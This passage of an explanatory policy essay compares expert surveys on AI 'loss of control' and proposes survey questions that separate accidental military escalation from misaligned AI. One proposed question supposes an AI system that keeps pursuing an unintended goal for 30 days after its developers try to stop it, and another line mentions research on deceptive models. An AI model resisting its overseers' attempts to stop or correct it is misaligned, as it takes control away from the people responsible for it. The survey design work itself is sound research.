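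Scholars of international relations would be a useful comparison, and the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary already polls them. It tries to contact every such scholar in the United States, so it doesn't have to choose a sample, but its results still depend on who replies. TRIP's *Snap Poll 19 Report* (2024) covers Gaza, trade, nuclear use, Ukraine and the American election. *Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) covers world affairs, including President Trump's first 100 days, and *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers the war with Iran. AI is not among the announced subjects of any of these polls.

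In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal describe a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that asked 350 foreign policy experts how advanced AI and the rules around it might affect the global order. The leading concerns included AI companies gaining power over the governments that oversee them, job losses, and democratic backsliding. The first of these is also a concern about losing control, but there states lose control to companies, which could happen without a flash war or a misaligned system.

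No published survey of international relations scholars appears to distinguish military escalation from misaligned systems, so any claim about what the field as a whole believes about "loss of control" rests on individual articles or on surveys of other groups.

### Questions that would separate the two beliefs

Surveys of AI specialists show that researchers can ask about dangers separately. In 2020 the organisers of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* sent 135 safety and governance researchers a list of distinct scenarios and asked which were most likely, and 75 replied. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also had experts judge risks one by one. A survey of security professionals could do the same with four questions:

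1. *Escalation.* "How likely is it that, by the end of 2036, automated weapons or warning systems will draw two states into fighting that kills at least 1,000 people and that neither government had decided to start? Count errors, speed and misplaced trust. Do not count systems that resist their own operators."
2. *Misalignment.* "How likely is it that, by the end of 2036, an AI system will keep pursuing a goal its developers and users did not intend for at least 30 days after they try to stop it? Count cases that involve no armed forces. Do not count systems that a person is directing."
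3. *Supervision.* "How likely is it that, by the end of 2036, your country's forces will routinely use weapons that attack without a person approving each target, but that an officer can switch off?"
4. *Overlap.* "How likely is it that a single event will fit both the escalation and the misalignment descriptions?"

An early-warning officer might answer 20%, 1% and 90% to the first three questions, and a researcher who studies deceptive models might answer 2%, 20% and 90%. If asked IST's shorter question, both could have said 20%, or both 90%. Analysts would use the overlap question to avoid counting one event twice.

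Fixed dates and thresholds let researchers check the forecasts later, though the thresholds are arbitrary and some respondents would dislike putting numbers on such events. The 30 days also give a rough measure of persistence, which Stix and colleagues could not estimate separately from severity.

The nuclear question needs only a follow-up. People who want a human to make the decision could say whether their main reason is that a machine might be wrong, that it might pursue something its makers did not intend, or that a person should be accountable.

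IST has invited researchers to propose further analysis. They could check the existing answers to see whether people who ranked unintended military escalation highly also gave higher odds of AI operating outside human control. That pattern would suggest that at least some respondents had escalation in mind. In a future round, interviewers could ask people what event they were picturing.

A future survey could also test the wording by randomly giving half the respondents the short version and half the version with "no way to regain it". Random assignment would make the comparison fair among the people who take part, even if they are not typical of the profession. With only 111 people, though, the margin of error on the difference between two shares near 50% would be about 19 points, so the test would detect only a large effect. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 190 people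 in each half, or about 380 in total, which is more than IST invited.
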